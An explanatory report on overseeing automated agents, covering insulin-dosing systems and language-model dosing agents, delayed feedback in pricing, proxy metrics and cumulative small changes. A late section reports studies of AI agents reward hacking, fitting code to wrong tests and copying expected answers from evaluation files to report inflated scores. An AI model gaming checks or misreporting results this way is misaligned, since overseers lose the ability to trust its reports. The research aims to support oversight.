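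*Postprandial glucose management of people with insulin-treated diabetes* reports that glucose control after eating may remain poor even with a bolus before the meal. Users of the iLet need only report whether a meal is usual, larger or smaller for them. As of January 2026, Lal and colleagues found no commercial system with regulatory clearance for use without any meal announcement.

Some OpenAPS users have chosen on their own to stop announcing meals altogether, leaving the algorithm to deliver frequent tiny boluses when glucose rises unexpectedly. In the CLOSE-IT trial, adults used a phone version of OpenAPS with meal announcements for 12 weeks, and researchers then randomly assigned them to continue or stop announcing. After 12 more weeks, the group that stopped spent 66% of the time with glucose in the target range, against 69% for the group that continued. After adjustment for differences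 at the start, the gap was 2.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.2 points worse to 1.7 points better for the group that stopped. That met the trial's standard for being no worse, though the results are preliminary and the trial excluded people on low-carbohydrate diets. Dropping announcements saves the user work but shifts some of it to whoever sets up the algorithm, and Lal and colleagues stress that OpenAPS has more adjustable settings than any other system and that few specialists can tune them all.

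### Who oversees what

The user oversees the system on the shortest timescale. They announce meals and exercise, replace the infusion set, check doubtful readings with a finger prick, and take over when automation stops. They don't approve doses, and some systems give them little power to change doses. MiniMed 780G users can't alter the suggested bolus, and iLet users can't give a manual bolus at all. Some people get around such restrictions by reporting carbohydrates they haven't eaten. ADCES warns that these "fake carbs" raise the risk of low glucose. The false entries also go into the record that a clinician will later use to judge the system.

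Over weeks and months, clinicians help choose the system, set it up and review the stored data. *Toward fully algorithmic care for type 1 diabetes* argues that when a certified system is working well, clinicians should make fewer routine changes to settings and concentrate on training, scheduled reviews and events such as pregnancy, illness, repeated low glucose or a device failure. Clinicians can also waste effort on settings that don't affect automated dosing. Sherr and colleagues report that the settings that affect dosing differ between systems, and that on Omnipod 5 only the glucose target does.

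The manufacturer writes the algorithm, sets its limits, supplies updates and runs a helpline. When the sensor, pump and algorithm come from different companies, it may not be clear which of them should investigate a fault. Sherr and colleagues raise this problem but do not resolve it. The regulator decides which systems companies may sell and for whom, collects reports of harm and classifies recalls. Only the manufacturer and the regulator can detect a fault that affects one user in a thousand.

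None of these roles clearly covers the fallback state. When automation stops, many pumps return to basal rates programmed months earlier. The person's needs may have changed since then, especially in a growing child, and nobody notices because the algorithm has been compensating. Sherr and colleagues recommend updating these rates periodically even though the pump rarely uses them. They also worry that people who rely on automation will lose practice at dosing for themselves. The iLet has no manual mode, so after 72 hours without its sensor the user needs another way to take insulin.

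Making the system stop more readily has drawbacks. According to a discussion on ConsultantLive, a medical news site, too many safety-driven exits from automation can worsen glucose control. Each exit also sets off an alarm, and people who get many alarms stop responding to them.

### Trial results and the current guideline

Trials usually report time in range, the share of the day that a person's glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Most people with type 1 diabetes aim for at least 70%. In the iDCL trial, automated delivery raised time in range from 61% to 71% over six months, a gain of about 2.4 hours a day, without more episodes of severe low glucose. In the ADAPT trial, HbA1c, a slow measure of average glucose, fell by 1.4 percentage points with automated delivery and by 0.2 with daily injections and a continuous sensor. *Toward fully algorithmic care for type 1 diabetes* reports both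 results. *Closed-loop systems* reports that, across trials of hybrid systems, time in range rose by 6 to 28 percentage points and HbA1c fell by 0.1 to 1.4 points.

The range is wide because results depend heavily on the comparison and on the people involved. Sherr and colleagues caution that trials mostly enrolled selected participants who could manage their own care and had good training. The results therefore reflect the user's skill as well as the algorithm, and may not carry over to someone with less support. Leonard, Kamboj and Ebekozien (2026), in *Standards of Care to Practice*, put use of recommended insulin delivery technology at under 30% of people with type 1 diabetes.

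The evidence for type 2 diabetes is newer. *Challenges in and opportunities for individualising diabetes technology* (Bruttomesso, Petrie and colleagues, 2026) reports lower HbA1c and more time in range, with no increase in low glucose. *Efficacy and Safety of Automated Insulin Delivery* (Di Molfetta, Di Gioia and colleagues, 2026) describes the studies as few and often small.

Guidelines have nevertheless moved quickly. In its standards for 2025, the American Diabetes Association (2025) already preferred automated delivery for people with type 1 diabetes who could use the device, alone or with a caregiver. It also recommended offering a pump to people with type 2 diabetes on several injections a day. In December 2025, it announced that the 2026 edition dropped certain treatment requirements for starting on a pump or an automated system (American Diabetes Association, 2025). Close Concerns'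 *ADA publishes 2026 Standards of Care*, a trade newsletter's account, reports that automated delivery is now "the preferred insulin delivery system" for type 1 diabetes and for people with type 2 diabetes who take several injections a day or use a pump. Clinicians no longer need to wait for particular antibody results, a test of how much insulin the body still makes, or a minimum time on insulin. A separate recommendation requires prescribers to make sure that users and caregivers get thorough training, including in troubleshooting. This training matters more as the systems reach people unlike the early trial participants.

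### When the reading is wrong

Subtracting active insulin accounts for delay but not for false sensor readings. In November 2025, Abbott told customers to stop using certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors because they gave falsely low readings. FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* lists the recall in the agency's most serious class. By January 7, 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault.

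The US regulator's notice describes how people can be harmed when they trust a falsely low reading and eat too much carbohydrate, or skip or delay insulin. The notice doesn't attribute any of the injuries or deaths to automated dosing, but the same sensors can feed automated pumps. ADCES lists the Libre 3 Plus as compatible with four of the five systems in its comparison, and an algorithm that received falsely low readings would probably cut insulin too.

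A constant sensor error doesn't show up in the loop's own records. If a sensor reads 40 mg/dL too low and the controller holds the reading at 110, true glucose stays at 150 while the log shows perfect control. If the sensor reads 40 too high, true glucose stays at 70, on the edge of dangerously low. Better forecasts and smaller steps don't help, because the controller is working correctly on bad data. Detecting the error requires an independent measurement, and the FDA advises using a blood glucose meter when readings don't match symptoms or expectations. That works for someone who feels unwell, but a person whose glucose is moderately high for two weeks may feel nothing unusual.

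### A language model as the controller

Commercial systems work from numbers, so they can't use a remark such as "I'm skipping lunch to go hiking", but a language model could. In *DiabAgent*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested one on simulated patients. They built 212 tasks, each lasting 72 simulated hours, from 32 scenario designs including cancelled meals, exercise, illness, leaking infusion sets and faulty sensors. The agent made a decision every hour, plus up to six more a day in response to events. It could give insulin, change the basal rate, request a finger prick, offer carbohydrate or replace the infusion set. In the main test, nobody told it about meals or other events.

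The score runs from 0 to 100. Time with glucose between 72 and 144 mg/dL, a tighter range than usual, counts for 50%, avoiding low glucose for 35%, and keeping glucose steady for 15%. The agent averaged 73.5 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 71.2 for OpenAPS. With the four other models tested, it scored between 66.3 and 70.6.

The agent's 2.3-point lead over OpenAPS is hard to interpret because the two ran at different speeds. OpenAPS made a decision every 15 minutes. When it ran hourly, like the agent, it scored only 63.2, so the agent achieved much more per decision. But automated systems normally act every five minutes, and OpenAPS gained 2.8 points when its interval was shortened from 30 minutes to 15, so running it at its normal speed might have closed the gap. In three extra cases, however, a closed-loop controller built on OpenAPS ran every five minutes and still scored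 1 to 9 points below the agent. In two of those cases, the best arrangement combined them, with the fast controller adjusting basal insulin in the background while the agent made slower decisions. In the third, adding the fast controller made almost no difference.

Li and colleagues also compared two ways of improving the agent: giving it more information, and having it decide more often. They used two scenarios and ran each combination once.

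| Scenario | Hourly decisions, device data only | Hourly decisions, with meals and free-text reports | Gain from context | Gain from deciding every 15 minutes instead of every 120, device data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking infusion site | 55.2 | 98.4 | 43.2 | 10.5 |
| Mixed-intensity exercise | 82.1 | 97.9 | 15.7 | 3.7 |

In both scenarios, adding context helped about four times as much as deciding every 15 minutes instead of hourly. The more frequent decisions also used about 4.2 times as much model input. In the leak scenario, meal times and amounts alone added only 4.9 points at the hourly interval, so nearly all the benefit of context came from the free text. This is more encouraging for planned exercise, which people can easily mention, than for a silent leak, which they can't report until they notice it.

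Memory also helped. In a seven-day test on six simulated patients, letting the agent keep its notes from one day to the next raised the average score from 71.1 to 74.4, and a daily review with a plan for the next day raised it to 78.7. The model itself didn't change. After a week, two copies of the same model could treat the same patient differently if their notes differed, so anyone overseeing such an agent would have to read its notes as well as its dosing log.

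One case suggests how an agent can help when a sensor is wrong. A simulated nine-year-old girl received a meal bolus but missed breakfast and then exercised, while her sensor read too high. The agent requested a finger prick, which measured 50 mg/dL when the sensor had shown about 94, and treated the low glucose with carbohydrate. It recorded the error and checked again the next morning. By the third morning, it was cutting basal insulin before her glucose began to fall. Her glucose was below 70 mg/dL for 3.5% of the time, against 11% with OpenAPS. The agent did better because it sought a second measurement, which OpenAPS did not do in this test.

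### The leaking infusion set

The same model failed badly with a simulated adolescent girl whose infusion set leaked on and off for three days, while her sensor sometimes read too high. The leak began in the first half hour and cut the insulin reaching her body to 15% of what the pump sent. The agent found the sensor error with finger pricks. It then blamed unreported food or a change in her insulin needs for the weak response to insulin, and kept dosing. At hour 13 it replaced the infusion set, and delivery returned to 100%.

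The leak came back at about hour 24 and again at about hour 48 with the same symptoms, but the agent never replaced the infusion set again. At hour 50, with the sensor at the top of its display range, it gave another 2.5 units. Over the three days it requested 60 boluses. The pump delivered 59 and rejected one because it came too soon after the last. She spent 10.7% of the time in the target range, compared with 44.6% under OpenAPS. The agent scored 47.4 and OpenAPS scored 66.2.

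Li and colleagues conclude that the agent found the fault once but did not test that explanation again. A reviewer approving its doses one at a time might well have made the same mistake, because the evidence of a fault was a series of doses that had far less effect than they should have.

A leak also makes the count of active insulin too high. The pump logs the full dose although most of it never reaches the body, so the controller subtracts insulin that isn't there. When only 15% gets through, a dose must be nearly seven times as large to have the same effect. If the agent had scaled up its doses to match, they would have become dangerously strong as soon as someone fixed the leak.

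ADCES advises people who use insulin pumps to check for ketones, which build up when the body lacks insulin, and to replace the infusion set if unexplained high glucose persists, for example above 300 mg/dL for more than two hours. They can follow this rule without diagnosing the cause, and it applies to repeated leaks as well as the first. Sherr and colleagues call infusion sets the "Achilles heel" of automated delivery, and most of the protection still comes from people who know to suspect them. Software could apply the same rule, which would help even an agent with a good record of reasoning about unusual events.

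### Fixed limits around a language model

Sarkar (2026), in *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control*, describes LLM-T1D, a system in which a language model proposes insulin doses but doesn't operate the pump directly. Sarkar used the decisions of a controller trained by reinforcement learning to train two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, to propose a dose and explain it in plain words. Every proposal goes through a fixed safety layer, which reduces any dose that would push active insulin above a limit for that patient. If glucose is near or below 100 mg/dL and falling by more than about 2 mg/dL a minute, the layer blocks everything except basal insulin. A separate check looks for contradictions, such as a large bolus proposed with the explanation that glucose is falling fast. When it finds one, the system discards the proposal, returns to a low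 basal rate and alerts a person.

Sarkar tested the system on 10 virtual adults and 10 virtual adolescents, with 100 randomised days for each. The conventional treatment used basal insulin and meal boluses, with realistic errors in estimating carbohydrates. Unlike the other controllers, it received information about meals. A failure means glucose below 40 or above 600 mg/dL.

| Virtual patients | Controller | Time in range | Failure rate |
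|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | Conventional treatment | 69.8% | 0.35% |
| Adults | Reinforcement learning | 69.1% | 2.79% |
| Adults | Llama 3.1 8B with safety layer | 73.5% | 1.60% |
| Adolescents | Conventional treatment | 70.2% | 0.00% |
| Adolescents | Reinforcement learning | 63.7% | 4.93% |
| Adolescents | Llama 3.1 8B with safety layer | 64.3% | 1.48% |

Sarkar credits the lower failure rate to the language model, which may smooth out extreme doses. The safety layer could explain it just as well, and the paper doesn't report how often the layer intervened. Adults spent more time in range with the language model than with conventional treatment, but their failure rate was over four times as high. Adolescents did worse on both measures. These worse results are partly due to the language model working without meal announcements. Catastrophic failures still occurred with the safety layer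 in place, although the paper presents it as strict formal verification.

The layer would also have done little for the girl with the leaking infusion set, because its limits all guard against too much insulin and she was getting too little. Guarding against too much is sensible, since low glucose can kill within hours. A cap on active insulin might have blocked some of the 59 boluses, but it wouldn't have found the leak, and her glucose would have stayed just as high. Systems with fixed dosing limits also need a way to detect when doses stop working.

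### What simulators leave out

A simulator lets researchers test failures that they could never cause on purpose in a patient, and it let Li and colleagues score each run on true glucose, which no sensor provides. In 2008, the US regulator accepted UVA/Padova, the simulator Sarkar used, as a substitute for animal trials but not for human trials. Sarkar calls the work a pre-clinical simulation study and lists sensor noise, missing data, exercise, illness and changing insulin sensitivity among the conditions still to test. DiabetSim, the simulator used for the DiabAgent results, includes many of these conditions, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that its differences from real physiology limit what their results mean for patients.

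Both studies were also too short to show whether a small bias in an agent's dosing would matter over a few months. Most DiabAgent tasks lasted three days and Sarkar's lasted one, far less than the period that an HbA1c result covers. The simulated patients behave as the scenario dictates, so they don't enter false carbohydrate amounts, ignore alarms or forget how to dose by hand.

Sarkar proposes moving to clinical use in stages. The first is to replay stored data from real pumps, and the next is shadow mode, in which the new controller recommends doses while the existing treatment continues. Supervised studies and outpatient trials would follow. The early stages are safe, but they can test only one decision at a time. The glucose readings in a stored record result from the doses the patient actually received. If the new controller would have given half a unit more at noon, every later reading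 would have been different, and the record can't show how.

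## Working out which adjustment caused which outcome

A supervisor who sees a bad result wants to know which adjustment caused it, so that someone can reverse that adjustment or change the rule behind it. This is hard to work out from the agent's history. Suppose an agent makes ten price changes and the quarterly margin then falls three points. The record shows only the combined effect of the ten changes and whatever the market did anyway, not the effect of each change. One bad change could explain the fall, but so could ten slightly bad ones, or one very bad change partly offset by nine good ones.

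Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback*, describe the same difficulty in advertising, where a sale may follow several adverts, and in medicine, where a patient's health may change after several treatments. They consider the problem hopeless for someone who only watches and doesn't know how the data arose, but a learner that chooses its own actions can do much better.

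### Two explanations for one sales record

Collecting more results doesn't always help to show which adjustment caused which outcome. Suppose an agent sets a shop's discount at 1% in week 1 and doubles it every week. From week 2, the shop records how many more units it sells than in a normal week. Under pattern A, each percentage point of discount adds 2 units to that week's sales and has no later effect. Under pattern B, each point adds 5 units to that week's sales but reduces the next week's by 6, because some customers bought early and others are now waiting for a better offer.

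| Week | Discount | Extra units under pattern A | Extra units under pattern B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 2×2 = 4 | 5×2 − 6×1 = 4 |
| 3 | 4% | 2×4 = 8 | 5×4 − 6×2 = 8 |
| 4 | 8% | 2×8 = 16 | 5×8 − 6×4 = 16 |
| 5 | None | 0 | 0 − 6×8 = −48 |

Each point of discount gains two units under pattern A and loses one under pattern B, so the patterns call for opposite decisions. But nobody can tell them apart by analysing weeks 2 to 4, because each discount is exactly twice the one before. The difference shows only when the agent stops doubling the discount. If pattern B is true, a supervisor who ends the discounts in week 5 will see sales collapse and may well conclude that ending them was a mistake.

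### Why the agent's own log misleads

Agents all follow some rule that ties their adjustments to conditions. An insulin controller gives more insulin when glucose is high, so the hours with the most insulin in its log also tend to be hours with high glucose. Someone reading the log could wrongly conclude that insulin raises glucose. If a pricing agent discounts when demand weakens, low prices will likewise coincide with poor sales. An agent's readings can also include the effects of its own actions. In 2010, for example, a program executing a large sell order set its pace by trading volume, which its own selling had helped to raise.

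When an agent controls a variable very well, its actions seem to have no effect on it. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a simple controller that holds a variable at a target against a random disturbance. Only the controller's output kept the variable steady, yet the correlation between the output and the variable was 0.002, indistinguishable from zero. The correlation between the output and the disturbance was −0.999, although the controller sensed only the variable.

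Both numbers result from effective control. The controller's output cancels the disturbance almost exactly, so the output mirrors the disturbance and the variable hardly moves. In an insulin log, doses would vary widely from day to day while glucose stayed near 110 mg/dL. Kennaway found that adding a delay changed the correlations very little, as long as the gain was low enough to keep the loop stable.

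More data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025) notes that methods that ignore the feedback can give wrong estimates even with infinite data, because the same noise affects both the action and the measured result. According to Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023), this is partly why many plants and heating systems that log data around the clock don't always use the data to model the system.

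Some logs are still useful. *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021) describes a person who sets the heating each morning according to the temperature outside. If the settings were perfect, heating and outside temperature would be perfectly correlated, and no regression could separate their effects. If the person is slightly careless, the random errors weaken that correlation, and an ordinary regression on both variables recovers the true effect of each. This works only if the analyst has also measured the outside temperature. When Kennaway left a tenth of the disturbance's variance unmeasured, the controller's output and the measured disturbance together had a correlation of only 0.132 with the variable they largely determined, whereas the correlation would have been 1 if the whole disturbance had been measured.

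Agents built on language models also log their reasoning, which should make errors easier to trace. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude read 95 failed runs in full and mark where each error entered. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between an error and its visible symptom was 67% of the run. People had also labelled 88 of the runs, and in 37 of those Claude placed the error before the step they had marked as decisive. Some of that difference comes from definitions, since the human labels mark the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. In 72% of the failed runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Each run was a single task, without the months of overlapping outcomes that repeated adjustments can produce.

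### Ways to separate the effects, and what they cost

Deliberately varying the settings at random helps show which adjustment caused which outcome, as the careless householder's accidental variation does. In the discount example, repeating the 4% discount in week 4 would have produced 8 extra units under pattern A and a loss of 4 under pattern B, so one week would have been enough to distinguish the two patterns. For engineering systems, Enqvist writes in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems* that feedback data can yield an accurate model if the target varies enough and the model's description of the noise is flexible enough.

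The agent has to vary its setting enough for the effect to be distinguishable from noise. If other causes make the outcome vary with a standard deviation of σ, and the agent varies its setting at random with a standard deviation of s, then n independent readings give the effect per unit of the setting with a standard error of about σ/(s√n). For example, if a shop's weekly sales vary by 50 units for other reasons, random price changes of about 1% give a standard error of 5 units per percentage point after 100 independent readings. With price changes half as large, the shop needs 400 readings for the same precision, so changes small enough to be harmless may be too small to measure the effect well.

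Learning what an adjustment does also costs money. *Structured Dynamic Pricing* (2023) discusses "uninformative prices", at which different theories of demand predict the same sales. Such a price can also be the most profitable one, so an agent has to charge a different price and give up revenue to learn which theory is right. In medicine, safety limits experimentation, because nobody should randomise a dose beyond the range in which every option is acceptable.

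Health researchers already run experiments of this kind, called micro-randomised trials, in which software randomly chooses between options, such as sending a message or not, hundreds or thousands of times per person (*Estimating Causal Effects for Binary Outcomes Using Per-Decision Inverse Probability Weighting*, 2023). *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (2025) analyses a trial with 210 decision points per person, at which a phone might suggest physical activity. The delayed outcome was a measure of habit in week 6. Suggestions at the start of the study affected this measure more than later ones did, so a reviewer who credited the most recent suggestions would have been wrong.

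*The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2020) points out that in these trials, the estimated delayed effect of one action averages over the actions that came after it. The measured effect of a change an agent makes on Monday therefore includes the agent's usual reactions on Tuesday and Wednesday. If someone retunes the agent, the old estimate may no longer apply.

To measure the agent's total effect, the organisation can pick some shops, customers or patients at random, leave them at the baseline, and compare them with those that the agent manages. Anything that affects both groups, such as a recession, cancels out. The comparison does not show the effect of any single adjustment. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, cite a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora on how many adverts listeners hear. A range of sophisticated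 methods based on observational data often misjudged the long-term effect that the experiment measured, and sometimes got its direction wrong.

The comparison group misses any improvements the agent makes, possibly for years. The method also needs enough separate units, and a single patient provides only one. It is less reliable when the groups influence each other, for example when customers leave the baseline shops for cheaper ones nearby.

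Staggering a change means introducing it in different places, such as shops, on different dates, ideally in random order. A holiday or a competitor's sale affects all the shops on the same date, while the effect of the change appears at about the same interval after each shop's start date. Staggering slows the rollout. When there is only one system to study, researchers can run a switchback experiment, which repeatedly turns a change on and off for the whole system.

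Switchbacks suffer from carryover, meaning earlier settings still affect the current reading, and long carryover is what makes these agents hard to supervise. According to Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, the error of a standard switchback shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/3), where T is the length of the experiment. Without carryover it could shrink as T^(−1/2). Reducing the error to a tenth would therefore take an experiment 1,000 times as long, instead of 100 times. Discarding the readings just after each switch nearly restores the faster rate. But switchbacks may be unsuitable when carryover is large, switching is expensive or the system changes quickly, according to *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024).

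The simplest way to tell which adjustment caused which outcome is to wait between changes, which also helps to keep a loop stable. *Nonstochastic Bandits with Composite Anonymous Feedback* (Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that sees only the sum of all current effects, where each action can have effects for up to d further rounds. The paper's algorithm holds each action for at least 2d+1 rounds and learns from the last d+1, when only that action still has any effect. If prices are set weekly and their effects last another eight weeks, each price would have to stay in place for at least 17 weeks, which allows about three tests a year.

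### How many independent outcomes a year provides

Even a well-designed experiment can't make slow outcomes appear sooner. If an outcome takes 30 days to appear, an agent that adjusts hourly makes 8,760 changes in a year, but the year contains only about 12 non-overlapping periods in which to see how a month of its behaviour turns out. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) makes a similar point about experiments, which can yield many observations but few independent assignments.

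This matters most when no failures have occurred. If each cycle has the same, independent probability p of failure, the probability of no failures in n cycles is (1−p)^n. The highest p still plausible at the 95% level makes this probability 0.05. Taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. The table uses the exact formula, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Outcome delay | Cycles in a year | Upper bound on failure rate after one year without failures | Failure-free years needed to show a rate below 1% |
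|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 365 | 0.8% | 0.8 |
| 7 days | 52 | 5.6% | 6 |
| 30 days | 12 | 22% | 25 |
| 90 days | 4 | 53% | 75 |

If each outcome takes 30 days to appear, an agent could go a year without an observed failure and still have a true failure rate above one cycle in five. Smaller or more frequent adjustments don't change that figure, but running the agent at many sites does. A hundred fully independent shops would produce the necessary 299 cycles in about three months. However, shops that share one agent, one season and the same competitors aren't fully independent, and a flaw in the agent could affect all of them in the same month. The calculation also assumes a constant failure rate, which is hard to believe over the 25 years a single shop would need.

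### What delay costs a learning agent

Theorists have worked out how much delay slows learning in a simplified setting called a multi-armed bandit. In each of T rounds, an agent picks one of K options, such as five possible prices, and eventually learns how well that option did. Its regret is how much worse it does in total than if it had picked the single best option, judged in hindsight, in every round.

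The theory distinguishes two cases. In the random (or stochastic) case, each option's results come from a fixed probability distribution, as they might with a stable group of customers. In the adversarial case, the results can change in any way from round to round. Despite the name, this case does not require an actual opponent, and it includes a market that shifts unpredictably.

*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) shows that delay adds a fixed amount to regret in the random case but multiplies it in the adversarial case. In the random case, the agent chooses without feedback for roughly the length of the delay, but late results are as informative as prompt ones. In the adversarial case, late results may describe conditions that have already passed. Joulani and colleagues handle this by running several copies of a learner, each of which waits for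 the result of its last choice before choosing again. With a constant delay of d rounds, there are d+1 copies, and each learns from only a fraction of the data.

Later work sharpened these results. The table shows how regret grows for five options and a delay of 20 rounds. It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so the numbers are useful only for comparison.

| Case | Growth of regret | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
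|---|---|---|---|
| No delay, either case | √(KT) | 224 | 2,236 |
| Random, agent sees each result separately | √(KT) + d | 244 | 2,256 |
| Random, agent sees only the sum | √(KT) + Kd | 324 | 2,336 |
| Adversarial, agent sees each result separately | √((K+d)T) | 500 | 5,000 |
| Adversarial, agent sees only the sum | √((d+1)KT) | 1,025 | 10,247 |

Over a million rounds, delay adds at most a few per cent to regret in the random case, but it at least doubles regret in the adversarial case. Losing track of which action produced which result adds surprisingly little regret in the random case. Pike-Burke and colleagues showed that an agent can learn from only the sum of the results arriving in each round if it knows the average delay and switches options rarely. In the adversarial case, the formula from Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues for an agent that sees only the sum gives about twice the regret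 of the formula in *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits* (2016), where each result arrives separately.

An agent usually can't know which case it faces. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that does nearly as well as possible in both. It starts by assuming that results are random, tests that assumption as feedback arrives, and switches to an adversarial method if the evidence against randomness becomes strong. It also occasionally retries rejected options in case they have improved. A supervisor who saw the agent return to a poor price might mistake such a retry for a fault.

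These results are more reassuring about average performance than about safety. Regret is a total, so one disastrous round hardly changes it, and a "fixed amount" of extra loss could mean losing a season's profit or a patient's health. The results also depend on the assumption that an action's direct effects end after d rounds, which fails when a customer leaves for good or a patient suffers lasting damage.

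### When a quick measurement can replace a slow one

Because slow outcomes are so scarce, most organisations base their decisions on proxies. In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) examine the two conditions that the standard method for using proxies requires. Surrogacy means that people with the same proxy value have the same expected slow outcome, whether or not they received the change. Comparability means that the relationship between proxy and outcome in past data still holds in the new case.

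*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) applies these conditions to price discounts. For surrogacy to hold, a discount must affect long-term customer retention only through things the company can soon measure, such as how much content customers use and how much they spend. The condition would fail if a discount led customers to expect and wait for the next one, because that change doesn't show in this month's spending.

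A proxy can also improve while the outcome gets worse, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. One cause is a direct harm that the proxy misses. Another is a hidden factor that affects both the proxy and the outcome, as *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains. For instance, people with more free time may use a service more this week and also stay with it longer. Past data would then make weekly use look like a cause of staying, but a change that pushed people to use the service more could still drive them away.

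Sigerson and colleagues drew on a workshop where 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities largely agreed that short-run and long-run effects rarely point in opposite directions. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. The participants also found that it is often hard to find a better proxy for a long-run measure than its short-run version. Short-run results are a less reliable guide to the size of an effect. At Pinterest, one effect on daily users shrank from 7% to 2.5%.

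The exceptions are changes to content quality, aggressive charging in games, and some pricing experiments. Facebook, for example, removed some quality rules from the ranking shown to a random group of users. Disabling the rules against clickbait and pages built to show adverts had the biggest impact. After one month, these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

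Hartog and colleagues are less confident in the standard method. In 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash, they found evidence against both surrogacy and comparability. They propose finding past experiments whose early effects resembled those of the new one, then using the long-run effects of those experiments to predict the new one's. They tested this by using the first 20 days of an experiment to predict its effect on day 55. This approach needs a large store of finished long experiments, which Sigerson and colleagues say few platforms have.

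The 95% agreement at Netflix also may not carry over to an agent that optimises the proxy. Suppose that, of 100 possible changes, 95 raise the proxy by 1 point and help the outcome, while five raise the proxy by 3 points and harm it. Someone who picks a change at random has a 95% chance of picking a helpful one, but an agent that keeps the five highest scorers will keep only harmful ones. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses the term "amplification" for the way optimisation makes a proxy's rare errors common.

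### AI agents that optimise a proxy over many rounds

Reward hacking means raising a score without achieving the score's purpose. Language models can do this in use, by responding to feedback from one round to the next, although it once seemed to be mainly a training problem. *LCO* (2026) defines this "in-context reward hacking" as a rise in helpfulness since the first round together with a fall in safety. A supervisor who tracked only helpfulness would see steady progress and miss the fall in safety.

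*COBALT* (2026) tested language models that revise their code after seeing test results, some of which were deliberately wrong. Even the latest models often changed their code to fit the wrong results, and extra training on such cases only partly solved the problem. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes a similar problem in experiments where one model repeatedly revised its work and another judged it. The judge's score kept rising while the real quality fell.

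Reported scores can be much higher than real performance. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes self-improving agents that could reach files from earlier evaluations and copied the expected answers. They scored 100% on a set of contract-analysis tasks, compared with 68.1% in a clean environment. Across six sets of tasks, the compromised runs always reported 100%, while the clean scores ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) adds that an agent's own judgement that it has finished or improved is also a proxy, which a capable agent can satisfy without improving its real results.

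Most of this evidence comes from code and text, where someone could check the true result soon afterwards. With a dose or a price, a gap between the agent's score and the true result could go unnoticed for months. Supervisors gain some protection if they judge the agent on evidence that is separate from its score. For example, a firm whose pricing agent works from weekly sales could keep a few shops at the baseline price for a year and compare their customer retention with that of the other shops, using records that the agent can't read.

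## When many permitted steps add up to an unapproved change

Keeping a few shops at the baseline price also lets a supervisor see how far the agent has moved prices in the others. Over a year, an agent can make many changes, each within its limits, and end at a price nobody would have approved at the start. The effects on customers may take months to appear, so the total change in price is one of the few warning signs a supervisor can measure right away.

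Repeated 1% rises can make an acceptable price unacceptable, but they get through because no single rise seems to make that difference. This is a version of the sorites paradox, which ancient writers credit to the Greek philosopher Eubulides. Taking one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, yet taking grains one at a time eventually leaves a single grain, which is not a heap.

The second premise in both arguments, that one more small step never makes a difference, is false. Philosophers disagree about how it fails for heaps. Some think that a heap stops being a heap at an exact number of grains, which nobody can know. Others think that "heap" can be true to a degree, and that each missing grain makes it slightly less true. The second view suits prices well, because each rise makes the price slightly less acceptable and 52 rises make it much less acceptable. A firm doesn't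 have to settle the dispute. If it decides that a price may move 10% without review, the premise becomes false in the week the price passes that limit. The choice of 10% over 11% is somewhat arbitrary, but either limit would work.

Managers who adopt a rule that checks only the size of each step accept, without noticing, that many small steps are acceptable together if each is acceptable alone. Few would agree if they heard this argument stated. Delayed feedback makes the faulty premise look well supported, because each week a reviewer sees no harm from the previous week's change. Suppose a price rises 1% a week and customers take eight weeks to respond fully. By the time sales fully reflect the first 10% of the increase, the price is already up about 20%.

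### Three limits on the same agent

A price that rises 1% a week ends the year about 68% higher (1.01^52 ≈ 1.68), although each step is half of what a 2% weekly limit would allow. An agent that used the full 2% each week would raise the price by about 180%.

Steps of the same size in random directions mostly cancel. If each week's price change is equally likely to be 1% up or 1% down, the typical distance from the starting price grows with the square root of the number of steps. After 52 weeks it is about √52 × 1%, or 7%. A small bias in one direction is easy to miss. An agent that raised the price 31 times and cut it 21 times would appear to be moving it both ways, but the price would end the year about 10% higher.

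The table applies three possible rules to an item that starts at $10. The first caps each weekly step at 2%. The second caps the year's total change from the approved price at 10%. The third keeps the price within a fixed range of $8 to $13.

| What the agent does | Cap per step | Cap on total change | Absolute range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the price 1% every week | Never acts | Blocks the 10th rise, at $10.94 | Blocks the 27th rise, at $12.95 |
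| Raises the price 9% in one week | Blocks it | Allows it | Allows it |
| Moves 1% up or down at random | Never acts | Acts at some point in about 30% of years | Almost never acts |
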